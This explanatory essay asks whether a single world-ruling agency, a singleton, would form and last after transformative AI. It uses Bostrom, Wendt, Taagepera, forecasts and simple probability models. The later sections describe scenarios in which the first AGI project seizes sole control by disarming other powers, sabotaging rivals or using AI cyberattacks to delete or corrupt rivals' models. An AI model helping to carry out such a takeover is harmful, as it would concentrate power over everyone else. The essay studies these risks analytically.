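# Is a singleton a stable attractor for civilization after transformative AI?

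## What is a singleton, and what would make it a stable attractor?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule all the others. The world has been multipolar throughout recorded history, and even Rome at its height coexisted with Han China.

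The prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, has reopened the question of whether that will continue. The most important case for singletons is AI that can do nearly all the work people do, because that work includes policing, soldiering and administration. People often conflate three questions that could easily have different answers: whether a singleton would form, whether it would last, and what it would mean for a minority whose values are correct.

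### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the top agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The power to prevent threats matters more for stability. An agency that collected the whole world's taxes would still not be a singleton if a province could arm itself and secede.

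His examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world, and a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten or thwart. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines superintelligence as artificial systems that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

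Two further examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency in a broad sense. In the other, a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another spreads until it is universal. Once enough people have adopted it, outsiders do better by joining, provided the followers can monitor and enforce compliance. If the code is also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, the result is a singleton. Both examples use the phrase "decision-making agency" very loosely. A test on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, is whether humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent, which a world religion with quarrelling churches would presumably fail.

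A singleton can contain great diversity, because the definition specifies only who prevails in a conflict at the top, not how often the top agency intervenes. Bostrom compares the inside of a singleton to a liberal democracy, where a huge variety of people pursue their own goals, and he allows that the inhabitants or their elected representatives might set the singleton's goals. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. It might also deliberately increase diversity if that served its goals. He warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and meddlesome as a large human bureaucracy. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry points out that a singleton need not support a civilization at all, and might destroy the existing one on taking power.

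Whether a government is a singleton also depends on which other civilizations are within reach. A world government on Earth would not count if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach, since it could not rule out a threat from them. Several singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. A government might therefore be a singleton for centuries and stop being one when a colony ship escapes its control.

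### World governments, hegemons, dominant institutions and lock-in

The nearest everyday idea to a singleton is world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines as all humankind united under one common political authority. Bostrom treats it as one type of singleton among many. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the international-relations theorist Alexander Wendt uses a related but stricter idea, which requires a global monopoly on the *legitimate* use of organized violence. A dictatorship that ruled the world by terror alone would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense but not a state in Wendt's. Wendt's requirements are otherwise loose. Member countries could keep their own armies, economies and local politics, and they wouldn't need a single leader, as long as some structure could make binding decisions and command a collective response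 to threats. He thought that a completed European Union, extended to the whole globe, would qualify. Whether it would also be a singleton depends on whether a member could use its own army to secede successfully.

A hegemon is the strongest power in a multipolar world. It often gets its way, but other powers can still refuse. The usual example is the United States in the late 1940s, when it alone had atomic bombs. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, attributes its failure to make itself a singleton to "quintessentially human considerations". It may also have lacked the means. In the comments on a reading-group post by KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, one reader suggested that the United States could have won world domination by bombing Soviet cities early, then using new bombs before the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from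 losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe.

They disagreed about whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A power that has this advantage but declines to use it remains a hegemon. A given level of ability can achieve much more when there are no opponents. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, includes his "wise singleton sustainability threshold", the level of capability at which a patient, internally coordinated agency that is savvy about existential risks and has no opponents could take over much of the accessible universe. The threshold appears to be low enough that human intelligence would meet it.

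AI could be the source of such an advantage. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI good enough that one could build a system to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research and capability rises very fast. If a large intelligence explosion followed the first AGI, the project that built that AGI might reach superintelligence well before anyone else. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the project could then become a de facto world government unless other actors checked it quickly.

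That scenario assumes the project can align its systems. Finnveden et al. call an AI system aligned with an institution's goal if it competently acts to further the goal and its failures are honest mistakes rather than attempts to defeat it. They use this idea to describe a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of stably loyal AI agents, and tries to keep its coercive power for as long as possible. Such an institution would be a singleton if it had no rivals within reach, but many singletons would not be dominant institutions. For example, a shared moral code needs no AI police, and a world republic might depend on human officials who could one day refuse orders.

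Unlike a singleton, which is a form of rule, lock-in is an event. *AGI and Lock-in* defines an important feature of the long-term future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in as the point at which key aspects of civilization's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because it raises the question of who would be doing the changing, which is hard to answer when the powerful agents have disliked certain changes since they came into existence.

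Lock-in can happen without a singleton. If many independent groups sent colonizing fleets in different directions, so that no one could ever coordinate them again, a world without a singleton would be locked in. A singleton can also exist without locked-in values, as in a world republic whose voters change their minds every generation. Value drift, an unintended change over time in the goals that an agent or institution acts on, could likewise leave a singleton in full control but with purposes far from those of its founders.

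### What a singleton could prevent, and what it could ruin

All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom's case for wanting a good one rests on this. A singleton could stop arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. It could prevent a race to colonize space that used up the resources there, which the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts without a singleton. If it formed early enough and on fair terms, it could keep one state or clique from seizing a decisive technological lead and taking nearly everything. And by changing which traits spread, it could block evolutionary competition that favoured grim ways of life.

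The main danger of a singleton is that if it turns out bad, so does the whole civilization. Bostrom lists what can correct a stagnating state in a divided world: competitors overtake it, neighbours invade, people emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and better-run societies give reformers a model. None of these would correct a bad singleton, though a good one might keep a range of different societies inside it as insurance. Bostrom's other drawbacks are extra bureaucracy and the risk of trying to found a singleton by force while strong opponents still exist.

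The stakes are high for anyone who does not share the ruler's moral views. Suppose a minority has correct values, meaning the moral view that is right or, if none is, the one the speaker would endorse after full reflection. That minority might hold a country, or eventually a few star systems, in a multipolar world, but under a singleton it has only what the singleton allows. How much the singleton allows will depend partly on how it values additional resources. If its values are satiable, a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost completely, so it loses little by giving the rest away. If its values are linear, each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last, so it loses as much by giving up the thousandth galaxy as the first. Even then, there may be room for moral trade, in which parties with different moral views each get more of what they think good.

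### Entry, persistence and recovery

An attractor is a state that a system tends to enter from many starting points and return to after a disturbance. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and rolls back there if nudged. Wendt takes the word from the theory of self-organizing systems, where it describes a self-sustaining pattern that a system moves toward and locks into.

Writers on the long-term future have sometimes used "attractor" in a weaker sense. An earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* defines an "attractor state" as a set of fine-grained states the world could be in at one moment such that, once the world enters the set, it tends to stay there for an extremely long time. The 2021 version calls this a "persistent state", which seems the better name. Their clearest example is human extinction. The chance that humanity would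 evolve a second time is tiny, so extinction is about as persistent as a state can be, but this gives no reason to think that humanity is heading for it.

The claim that a singleton is a stable attractor therefore has three parts. *Entry* means that many paths lead to a singleton. *Persistence* means that few paths lead out of it. *Recovery* means that if a singleton breaks up, the world tends to return to one. Each can be expressed as a chance per century, where *e* is the chance that a multipolar world that has never had a singleton becomes one, *x* is the chance that an existing singleton breaks up, and *r* is the chance that a singleton forms again after a break-up. A strong attractor has a high *e*, a low *x* and a high *r*.

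If *x* is constant, a singleton's expected lifetime is 1/*x* centuries, so a risk of one in a thousand per century gives 100,000 years. If *x* is zero, the singleton is an absorbing state, which the world never leaves once it enters, and *r* doesn't matter. Bostrom writes that a singleton with good enough surveillance, mind control and other security technology might be "perpetually stable", which is a claim about *x*. His separate "singleton hypothesis" is about entry. It says that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is more likely true than not.

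A singleton can have one of the three properties without the others. An empire built by conquest could have entry alone. Wendt describes a world of states that recognize no rights in one another, where the strong absorb the weak until one state is left. If the conqueror never recognizes its subjects as full members, they eventually try to break away, and the world is divided again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant expected a universal monarchy to fail for a different reason. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's range grows, and that the despotism finally lapses into anarchy. Such an empire might rise again. But suppose the rebels won with weapons that brought about defence dominance, where holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. Then *e* and *x* were high, but *r* is now close to zero.

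An eighteenth-century plan for European union illustrates how an arrangement could persist once formed and still be hard to form. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent alliance, with a congress to judge their disputes and a duty to make joint war on any member that defied it. Rousseau thought that if this union existed for a single day it would last forever, because experience would convince everyone that they gained from it. He also thought that the princes would never agree to it and that only a revolution could bring it about. The plan covered only Europe, but the same reasoning could apply to the whole world. If a shock dissolved the union and a generation grew up without having lived under it, anyone trying to re-establish it would again face the problem of getting rulers to agree.

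A world union could also have recovery without the other two. It might form by a fluke, for example if a pandemic spared one country and that country took charge of the rest. Every century or two the union might collapse in a war of succession, and each time the survivors, who remember both the war and the peace before it, would rebuild it. Wendt gives collective memory a similar role, crediting the memory of the two world wars with helping European integration and expecting painful global memories to make a return to anarchy less attractive. A world that had never had the union would remember only its wars, so *e* could be tiny while *r* was large.

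Wendt claims much more than recovery. He holds that many paths lead to a world state and human choices matter along all of them, but every path eventually gets there, with any step backwards eventually balanced by two steps forward. On his account, even an Axis victory in the Second World War would only have delayed a world state. Either the conquered peoples would have revolted and restarted the process, or the victors would have come to recognize them, which would have created a world state. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that very little apart from death is beyond the power of human free will and social construction.

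A rival candidate for the attractor is continued anarchy, meaning a world without a central authority. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that anarchy eliminates states that fail to balance against threats, until only balancers remain. Wendt grants that this describes an attractor of the same type as his own. If Waltz is right, *e* is very low, and when a singleton does break up, its successors go back to balancing against one another.

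## Does the most stable arrangement win in the long run?

Even if a singleton is very unlikely to form in any one year, it could be likely to form over a great many years. *AGI and Lock-in* briefly argues that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, a society that lasts long enough should end up in one. If a permanent singleton had a 0.1% chance of forming each year, for example, the chance that the world is still multipolar would be 37% after 1,000 years and 0.7% after 5,000. Waltz could be right that states nearly always balance against a would-be ruler, but one failure would be enough, so a singleton would still win in the long run.

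### A two-state chain

A singleton might also break up. Suppose that a multipolar world becomes a singleton with probability *a* each year, and that an existing singleton breaks up with probability *b*. If *p* is the chance that the world is under a singleton this year, next year's chance is *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*. The first term covers a singleton that survives the year, and the second covers a multipolar world in which one forms. The chance stops changing when exits balance entries, so that *pb* = (1 − *p*)*a*, which gives

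*p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

This is also the share of years that the world spends under a singleton in the long run. If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 1%, multipolar periods last 1,000 years on average and singletons last 100, so the world spends about 100 of every 1,100 years under a singleton, or 9%. If *b* is only 0.001%, a singleton lasts 100,000 years on average and the share rises to 99%, even though singletons are no easier to form.

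*p* can take centuries to approach its final value. The gap shrinks by a fraction *a* + *b* each year, so in the 99% case it takes nearly 700 years to halve. If the world starts out multipolar, the chance of a singleton a century later is 9.5% with the durable kind and 6% with the fragile kind. Over the next hundred years, *a* matters far more than *b*.

History offers a rough estimate of *b*. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured how long large states and empires stayed above half their peak size. The median was 130 years, and it had not changed in 5,000 years. If the risk is constant, that median implies a *b* of about 0.53% per year, which with the same *a* gives singletons a share of 16%. This rate is probably too high for a singleton, since many of those empires fell to neighbours. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish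 and their local allies invaded. But for singletons to reach a 99% share, *b* would have to be about 500 times lower than the historical rate, and it is far from obvious that having no neighbours would reduce it that much.

The chain also treats all multipolar worlds alike, whether or not they have had a singleton. In the terms used earlier, it sets *e* equal to *r*. After the first break-up, only *r* matters. If the break-up made another singleton a hundred times harder to form, the 99% share would drop to 50%. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* argues that path dependence, the tendency of earlier events to constrain later ones, undermines any theory with a fixed political end state, including Wendt's. That seems too strong. A chain can allow for history by having separate states for multipolar worlds that have had a singleton and those that haven't, and it may still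 settle into stable long-run shares.

Game theorists have a more exact version of the idea that the most stable arrangement wins. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines an equilibrium as stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not approach zero as random disturbances shrink towards zero. Suppose accidents happen independently with probability *ε* per year, and that it takes two in the same year to create a singleton but three to destroy one. Then *a*, the yearly chance of creating a singleton, is *ε*², and *b*, the yearly chance of destroying one, is *ε*³, so the singleton's long-run share is 1/(1 + *ε*). When *ε* is 10%, the share is 91% and the average wait for a singleton is 100 years. When *ε* is 1%, the share is 99% but the wait is 10,000 years. Rarer accidents therefore increase the more stable arrangement's long-run share, but it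 takes much longer to arrive. In some models, the wait grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Other states that the world might never leave

A singleton that could break up would eventually give way to any permanent state, such as extinction. If there is any constant chance of extinction, however small, and no chance of recovery, the probability of extinction approaches 100% over time. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. So it makes more sense to ask whether a singleton would last a very long time than whether it would last forever.

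The more interesting rival to a singleton is a permanent plural order, in which several powers survive and none can ever overrule the rest. Suppose an undecided world has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a permanent singleton and a 0.3% chance of becoming a permanent plural order. The chance that it eventually becomes a singleton is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. Making the singleton more secure would not raise that chance, because both states are already permanent and the outcome depends only on how likely the world is to enter each one.

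Durability matters again if both singletons and plural orders can end. Suppose plural orders form three times as often, but singletons last 100,000 years on average and plural orders 10,000, and the world returns to the undecided state whenever either breaks up. In the long run, the world is then a singleton 76% of the time. The claim that the most stable arrangement wins therefore depends on the world repeatedly returning to the undecided state, which would not happen if the first lasting arrangement were permanent.

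Developments that could lead to each kind of order may occur within the same few decades. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists a global concentration of power and widespread space settlement among the developments that are fairly likely within present lifetimes and could have extremely persistent effects. Concentrated power could produce a singleton, while space settlement could produce a plural order if distance made settlements easy to defend.

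*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about superintelligent AI, estimates the odds for a race of this kind. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that it tries for a multipolar one. It also estimates that only a quarter of the unipolar attempts would avoid existential catastrophe, compared with three-quarters of the multipolar ones. The resulting odds are about 17% unipolar, 25% multipolar and 58% catastrophe. A multipolar outcome is therefore more likely than a unipolar one, even though the leading project is less likely to attempt it.

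These are one person's guesses, and the categories don't match Bostrom's. In one of the "multipolar" stories, the nuclear powers jointly build a superintelligence that serves all their governments and shapes the rest of history. In another, AI systems end up enforcing a treaty that no country can break by conquest. Both look a lot like singletons with several founders. The post also counts a world ruled by misaligned AI as a catastrophe, whether one system rules it or many, so more than half of the probability falls in a category that doesn't separate singletons from multipolar orders.

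### If the chance of entry falls

The argument from long periods assumes that the yearly chance of entering a singleton doesn't fade away. Suppose it starts at 0.5% and shrinks by 1% of itself every year. All the yearly chances then add up to 0.5, so the probability that a singleton ever forms is 1 − *e*^(−0.5) (here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). That is about 39%, even if the world lasts for a trillion years.

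Even if the yearly chance of a singleton forming keeps falling, one would eventually form unless the chances over all future years have a finite sum. If the chance fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so that it was ten times lower in year 1,000 than in year 100, the sum would still grow without limit.

The main opportunity to establish a lasting arrangement may be a short period in which AI upsets the balance of power. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* takes roughly this view, predicting a stable outcome soon after the first superintelligent systems, if not before. By contrast, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by only about a third this century, which would leave most of the uncertainty for later.

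*AGI and Lock-in* has a good reply to the objection that the chance of reaching a stable state will fade. If many stable states are reasonably likely now and later become very unlikely for good, something must already have stabilized. For example, if it became permanently impossible to form a singleton, that impossibility would itself be a stable feature of the world. This reply saves the general argument but weakens the case for singletons, because it shows only that some important feature of the world will probably become permanent.

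The risk of break-up could fade too. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution need not be perfectly stable at the start, because it could secure a few decades of stability and use them to work on staying stable for the next few hundred years. If the yearly risk started at 1% and fell by a fiftieth each year, the yearly risks would again add up to 0.5, and 61% of such singletons would never break up. A singleton might therefore be likely to last even if it was unlikely to form.

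### Assadi's three conditions

A world that reached neither a singleton nor a plural order safe from competition might have what Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is agriculture. Farming supports more people on a given area than foraging, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Assadi thinks that world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent such a future, and he finds it difficult to see what else could.

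A world government could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but have bad long-run effects. National elites might create one by gradually giving up power to global bodies. Assadi sees some convergence already, such as similar rules on human cloning in very different countries, but today's global bodies can't use force against a state that defies them. The other route is conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world GDP to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to about 95%. But several countries might accelerate together, and nuclear weapons let a poor country deter a rich one.

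He also warns against considering only the powers that already exist. Someone in the year 600 who wondered whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa might have compared Persia with Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

Multilateral coordination could achieve the same result without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced these rules themselves. Countries have also coordinated to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi thinks better bargaining, and perhaps new ways of making agreements binding, could extend such coordination much further. Preferences might also converge if most political disputes turn out to be about facts, or if careful reflection leads people to the same morality. He isn't confident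 of any of this, since technology might help deception more than transparency.

A strong defensive advantage removes the need to coordinate. Before ships could reach them, foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans could keep foraging no matter what farmers did elsewhere. Groups with uncompetitive values might likewise compete hard for a while, then live as they pleased once nobody could dislodge them.

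Two of the three conditions would amount to a singleton. A coalition strong enough to stop any member from breaking the rules would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and so would a world whose values had converged. Assadi acknowledges that the border between world government and coordination is fuzzy, and is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation. Only the defensive advantage clearly leads to a multipolar world. Competition could also become permanent without any of the three conditions. If technology stopped changing, the practices that worked best at that level of technology might stay dominant indefinitely.

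Assadi assumes for the sake of argument that an evolutionary future is inevitable if there is no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defensive advantage. Its probability is then at least the product of the chances that each condition fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the lower bound is 12.5%. He concludes that dismissing the possibility takes a specific set of highly confident beliefs, but the individual beliefs need not be very confident. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the bound is 0.8%. The second and third conditions may not be that likely to hold, though, because whatever made a world government fail might well make coordination harder too.

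He adds that a world government that lasted a million years before dissolving would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life. In the two-state chain, the share of time spent under world government also depends on how quickly a new one forms. If that happened within 1,000 years on average, world governments would still rule 99.9% of the time. But Assadi also argues that competition can change what people and other agents value, so the next government might have quite different aims from the last.

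### The trend from bands to states

Bostrom supports his singleton hypothesis with a trend. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now there are regional alliances and global institutions. Extrapolating the trend leads to a singleton. Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today.

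Taagepera tested the trend with an "effective number" of states, which gives more weight to large ones. This number is the square of the world's land area divided by the sum of the squares of each state's area. For example, four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land count as 3. By this measure, the number of political units fell from perhaps a million 5,000 years ago to 24 in 1995. The decline fits an exponential curve well, with the number halving about every 365 years. If the trend continues, it will reach 1, a single state, around the year 3800.

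The details are less favourable to Bostrom. The effective number was 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, and had risen to 24 by 1995. Measured by population instead of area, it was about 5 both in the year 100 and after 1800, then 15 in 1995, so by that measure there has been no clear trend for nineteen centuries. Taagepera also points out that many record-breaking empires grew by absorbing steppe, desert or tundra. Almost all of that land now belongs to some state, so to set a new record a state would have to take land from other states or merge with them. The largest states also didn't last any longer as they grew, so the trend is evidence about whether a singleton would form, not whether it would last.

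The projected date of a single world state depends heavily on which trend one extrapolates. Taagepera compares his own dates with earlier ones from Carneiro, Raoul Naroll and Louis Marano. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) combine several measures to get a date of 4600, and they warn that projections are not predictions. Another chapter of their book, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, gives separate dates based on the area and population of the largest state.

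| Projection | Date of a single world state |
| --- | --- |
| Naroll (1967) | 50% chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro (1978), number of political units | about 2300 |
| Marano (1973), area of the largest empire | about 3500 |
| Taagepera, effective number by area | about 3800 |
| Taagepera, effective number by population | about 4300 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, area of the largest state | about 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, population share of the largest state | about 5300 |

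*One World Government by 2150*, a LessWrong post, makes fun of the method. The record for the most votes cast in one election has doubled about every 30 years, and the post extrapolates that a single election should include everyone alive by 2150.

None of these curves allows for transformative AI, which could bring the date forward by thousands of years or make small states impossible to conquer. *More People and Yet Fewer States*, also from Taagepera and Nemčok's book, attributes the three main phases of empire growth to faster messages, carried first by runners, then by riders, then by modern engineering. Messages already cross the planet almost instantly, so AI would have to affect the size of states in some other way. In Taagepera's account of the jump around 600 BC, Persia learned to give provincial governors real power without letting them become independent princes. Loyal AI administrators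 might solve the same problem more completely.

Bostrom has other reasons besides the trend for thinking the hypothesis is "more likely true than not". He mentions surveillance, lie detection and AI as technologies that might help a singleton to form, though he thinks cryptography might hinder some kinds. Support for a singleton could also grow after a disaster, as the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. He gives no calculation. But the hypothesis requires only that a singleton of some type form at some point, even if it doesn't last. In the two-state chain with a constant *a*, one is certain to form eventually even when singletons exist only 9% of the time in the long run, so one can agree with Bostrom and still expect the world to be multipolar most of the time.

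### What forecasters say

*Will transformative AI result in a singleton*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, opened in November 2023 and is due to resolve in 2050. The community forecast was 50%, with a range of 17% to 74%, when 54 people had taken part, and had fallen to 33% when 59 had.

The fall is weak evidence, because only five forecasters had joined and a few people changing their minds can move a small group's forecast a long way. Nobody will find out who was right for decades, so forecasters get little feedback to correct a bad guess. The wording of the question also matters. Metaculus' narrower *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) stood at 3% with 58 forecasters, but it asks about a different outcome, since a company could dominate the economy without ruling anyone and a government could rule everyone without owning an AI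 company. Even a well-informed 33% would only estimate the chance that a singleton forms by about 2050, and would give no information about *b*.

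## Could a lead in AI grow into sole control?

The most discussed route to a singleton is a lead in AI so large that it becomes a decisive strategic advantage. If this could happen within a few months, the yearly chance of a singleton forming could stay low for all of history and then jump. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world, perhaps without having planned to.

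### The first AGI project as a world government

They argue that if alignment is achievable, the project has to decide what to align the AGI to. It would probably write a constitution for the AGI, but no constitution covers every case, and someone must have the power to amend it. The obvious answer is to give the project's governing board the final say. The board would then control the AGI and any later systems the project builds.

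MacAskill and Hadshar suggest, while calling it speculative, that after a large intelligence explosion the project could automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly and disarm the other military powers without bloodshed. It could also keep anyone else from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. Nobody else could make the project give power back, though it might choose to, for instance by releasing its models to everyone.

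How likely a lead in AI is to grow into sole control depends on the speed, duration and concentration of the intelligence explosion. A faster explosion makes a head start of a few months more valuable, while one that ended early would leave the leader only somewhat ahead. Concentration is how well the leading project can manage without outsiders, such as foreign chipmakers who could refuse to supply it. MacAskill and Hadshar don't estimate any of these factors. They claim only that current evidence can't rule out an explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated, which is a reason to prepare for one but not a prediction that it will happen.

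They think a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take control of it, or threaten to, once its growing power becomes obvious. They expect this would happen and would lead to a government project set up in haste and without other countries.

A government project has no such authority above it. Other countries could still try to force the leader to share its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by threatening war or threatening to withhold parts needed for chipmaking. A consortium of governments would be harder to stop because it would have more hard power and fewer adversaries, and could include the whole semiconductor supply chain. On this argument, a project already shared by several governments is the most likely to become a world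 government.

The argument that a company couldn't gain sole control is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the government noticing in time. A slow intelligence explosion would give officials years to react, but it is also unlikely to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. In a fast one, the time between the first clear signs and the point of no return could be too short to pass a law. If a company did gain control, MacAskill and Hadshar think autocracy would be a major risk. An AGI aligned to the chief executive would make that person a dictator, and one aligned to the company's governance rules would give power to its largest shareholders, unless the chief executive outwitted or ignored them.

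The prospect of a world government could also provoke the countries left out. They might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project's facilities. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want the project to promise outsiders large benefits and give them credible reassurance about their sovereignty. Making these commitments credible might be hard, since in this scenario the project could later break them.

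### When a lead grows

A head start doesn't always get bigger. Let *S* be a project's capability, and suppose that it grows according to

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *b*).

The left side is the speed at which capability grows, and *b* describes how quickly returns diminish. If *b* is 0, doubling capability doubles that speed. If *b* is 0.5, capability must quadruple to double the speed. If *b* is −1, doubling capability quadruples the speed. Suppose a leader starts with a capability of 1.1 and a rival with 1.0.

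| *b* | Time | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 1.02 |
| 0 | any | grows exponentially | grows exponentially | 1.10 |
| −1 | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

With diminishing returns the 10% lead almost disappears, and with increasing returns it becomes elevenfold. With increasing returns, the leader's capability would also become infinite shortly after *t* = 0.9, which is impossible for a real project, so the equation must break down before then. Suppose that capability has a ceiling of 50. The leader reaches it at *t* = 0.89, when the rival is at 9, and the rival reaches it at *t* = 0.98. The leader's large advantage is therefore brief, unless it uses that time to stop the rival.

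Langley's 2026 paper combines this growth equation with competitive exclusion, the ecological principle that two species living off the same limited resource can't coexist indefinitely. But sharing a scarce resource lets the early leader drive out its rivals only if *b* is negative. If scarcity takes the same percentage off both rivals' growth, the ratio of the larger to the smaller still rises only when the larger has higher percentage growth, which requires increasing returns. If *b* is positive, the smaller rival grows faster in percentage terms and the two converge, however scarce the resource is.

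Under the equation, both projects follow the same curve, with the rival a little behind. In all three cases, the rival takes between 0.09 and 0.1 units of time to reach the leader's starting point. It stays that far behind for as long as the equation holds, but the amount of progress made during the delay changes.

A lead becomes overwhelming only if capability doubles in much less time than the gap to the nearest rival. With a six-month gap, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, 64 times if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times if it doubles every two weeks. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a three-month lead would amount to at most one generation of models, which is unlikely to be enough to take over the world.

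There are some reasons to expect diminishing returns. The best-known scaling laws show that each further reduction of the same size in a model's prediction errors requires multiplying the computing power used to train it. Training methods seem to have improved by a fairly steady percentage each year, even though the number of researchers has risen fast, so each researcher may be contributing less. An intelligence explosion would also need chips and electricity, and people still take months or years to build factories and power plants. Early scenarios in which an AI improved itself within hours assumed that it would think at roughly the speed of a computer processor, which performs billions of steps a second, but current models produce at most a few thousand tokens, or word fragments, a second.

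This evidence is only suggestive. Prediction error is a strange measure of power, and a small drop in it might be the difference between an AI that can run a company and one that can't. AI systems might also learn to improve themselves without a new training run, or improve the software around a model, which can take hours instead of months. *b* seems more likely than not to be positive now, but it could become negative once AI does nearly all of the research.

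Even a very large lead in AI capability would give sole control only if the leader turned it into power over others before a rival caught up. Winning elections takes years, and earning enough to buy most of the world's computer chips would probably take longer than a few months. A cyberattack could be much quicker. An AI that got into a rival's computers could delete the rival's models or plant small errors that spoiled its training runs. But the rival would have its own AI guarding those computers, and if the race was close, that AI would be only slightly weaker than the attacker.

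### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might get a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. He sets aside whether other countries would go to war to prevent it.

Economies have long grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, one that starts out eight times as large stays eight times as large. AI that could do both mental and physical work might change this. A country could spend its output on AI workers and robots, whose output would pay for still more of them, so growth would keep accelerating. Davidson illustrates this by applying the *b* = −1 case of the equation above to GDP. On that curve, a country with 60% of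 world output would have 93% by the time its economy had grown 25-fold. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, this argument doesn't apply.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade with one another grow as a unit. The United States has about 25% of world output. If everyone else formed a trading bloc with the other 75%, the bloc would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might get a country past half. Like Assadi, he uses Britain's rise in the industrial revolution as a guide, but he puts that rise at eightfold. A similar rise relative to other countries would take the United States to about 70% of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than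 half.

No country is self-sufficient, however. Many countries contribute to making advanced chips, and to make them alone, the United States would have to rediscover everything that the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson answers that if cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could threaten to cut off trade to get a favourable deal, or reduce its dependence gradually. Once economies doubled every few weeks, a few weeks of slow growth would be a small sacrifice for permanent dominance. This argument seems right if the losses are about equal, but a leader that relied on a few foreign machines could lose much more than its rivals.

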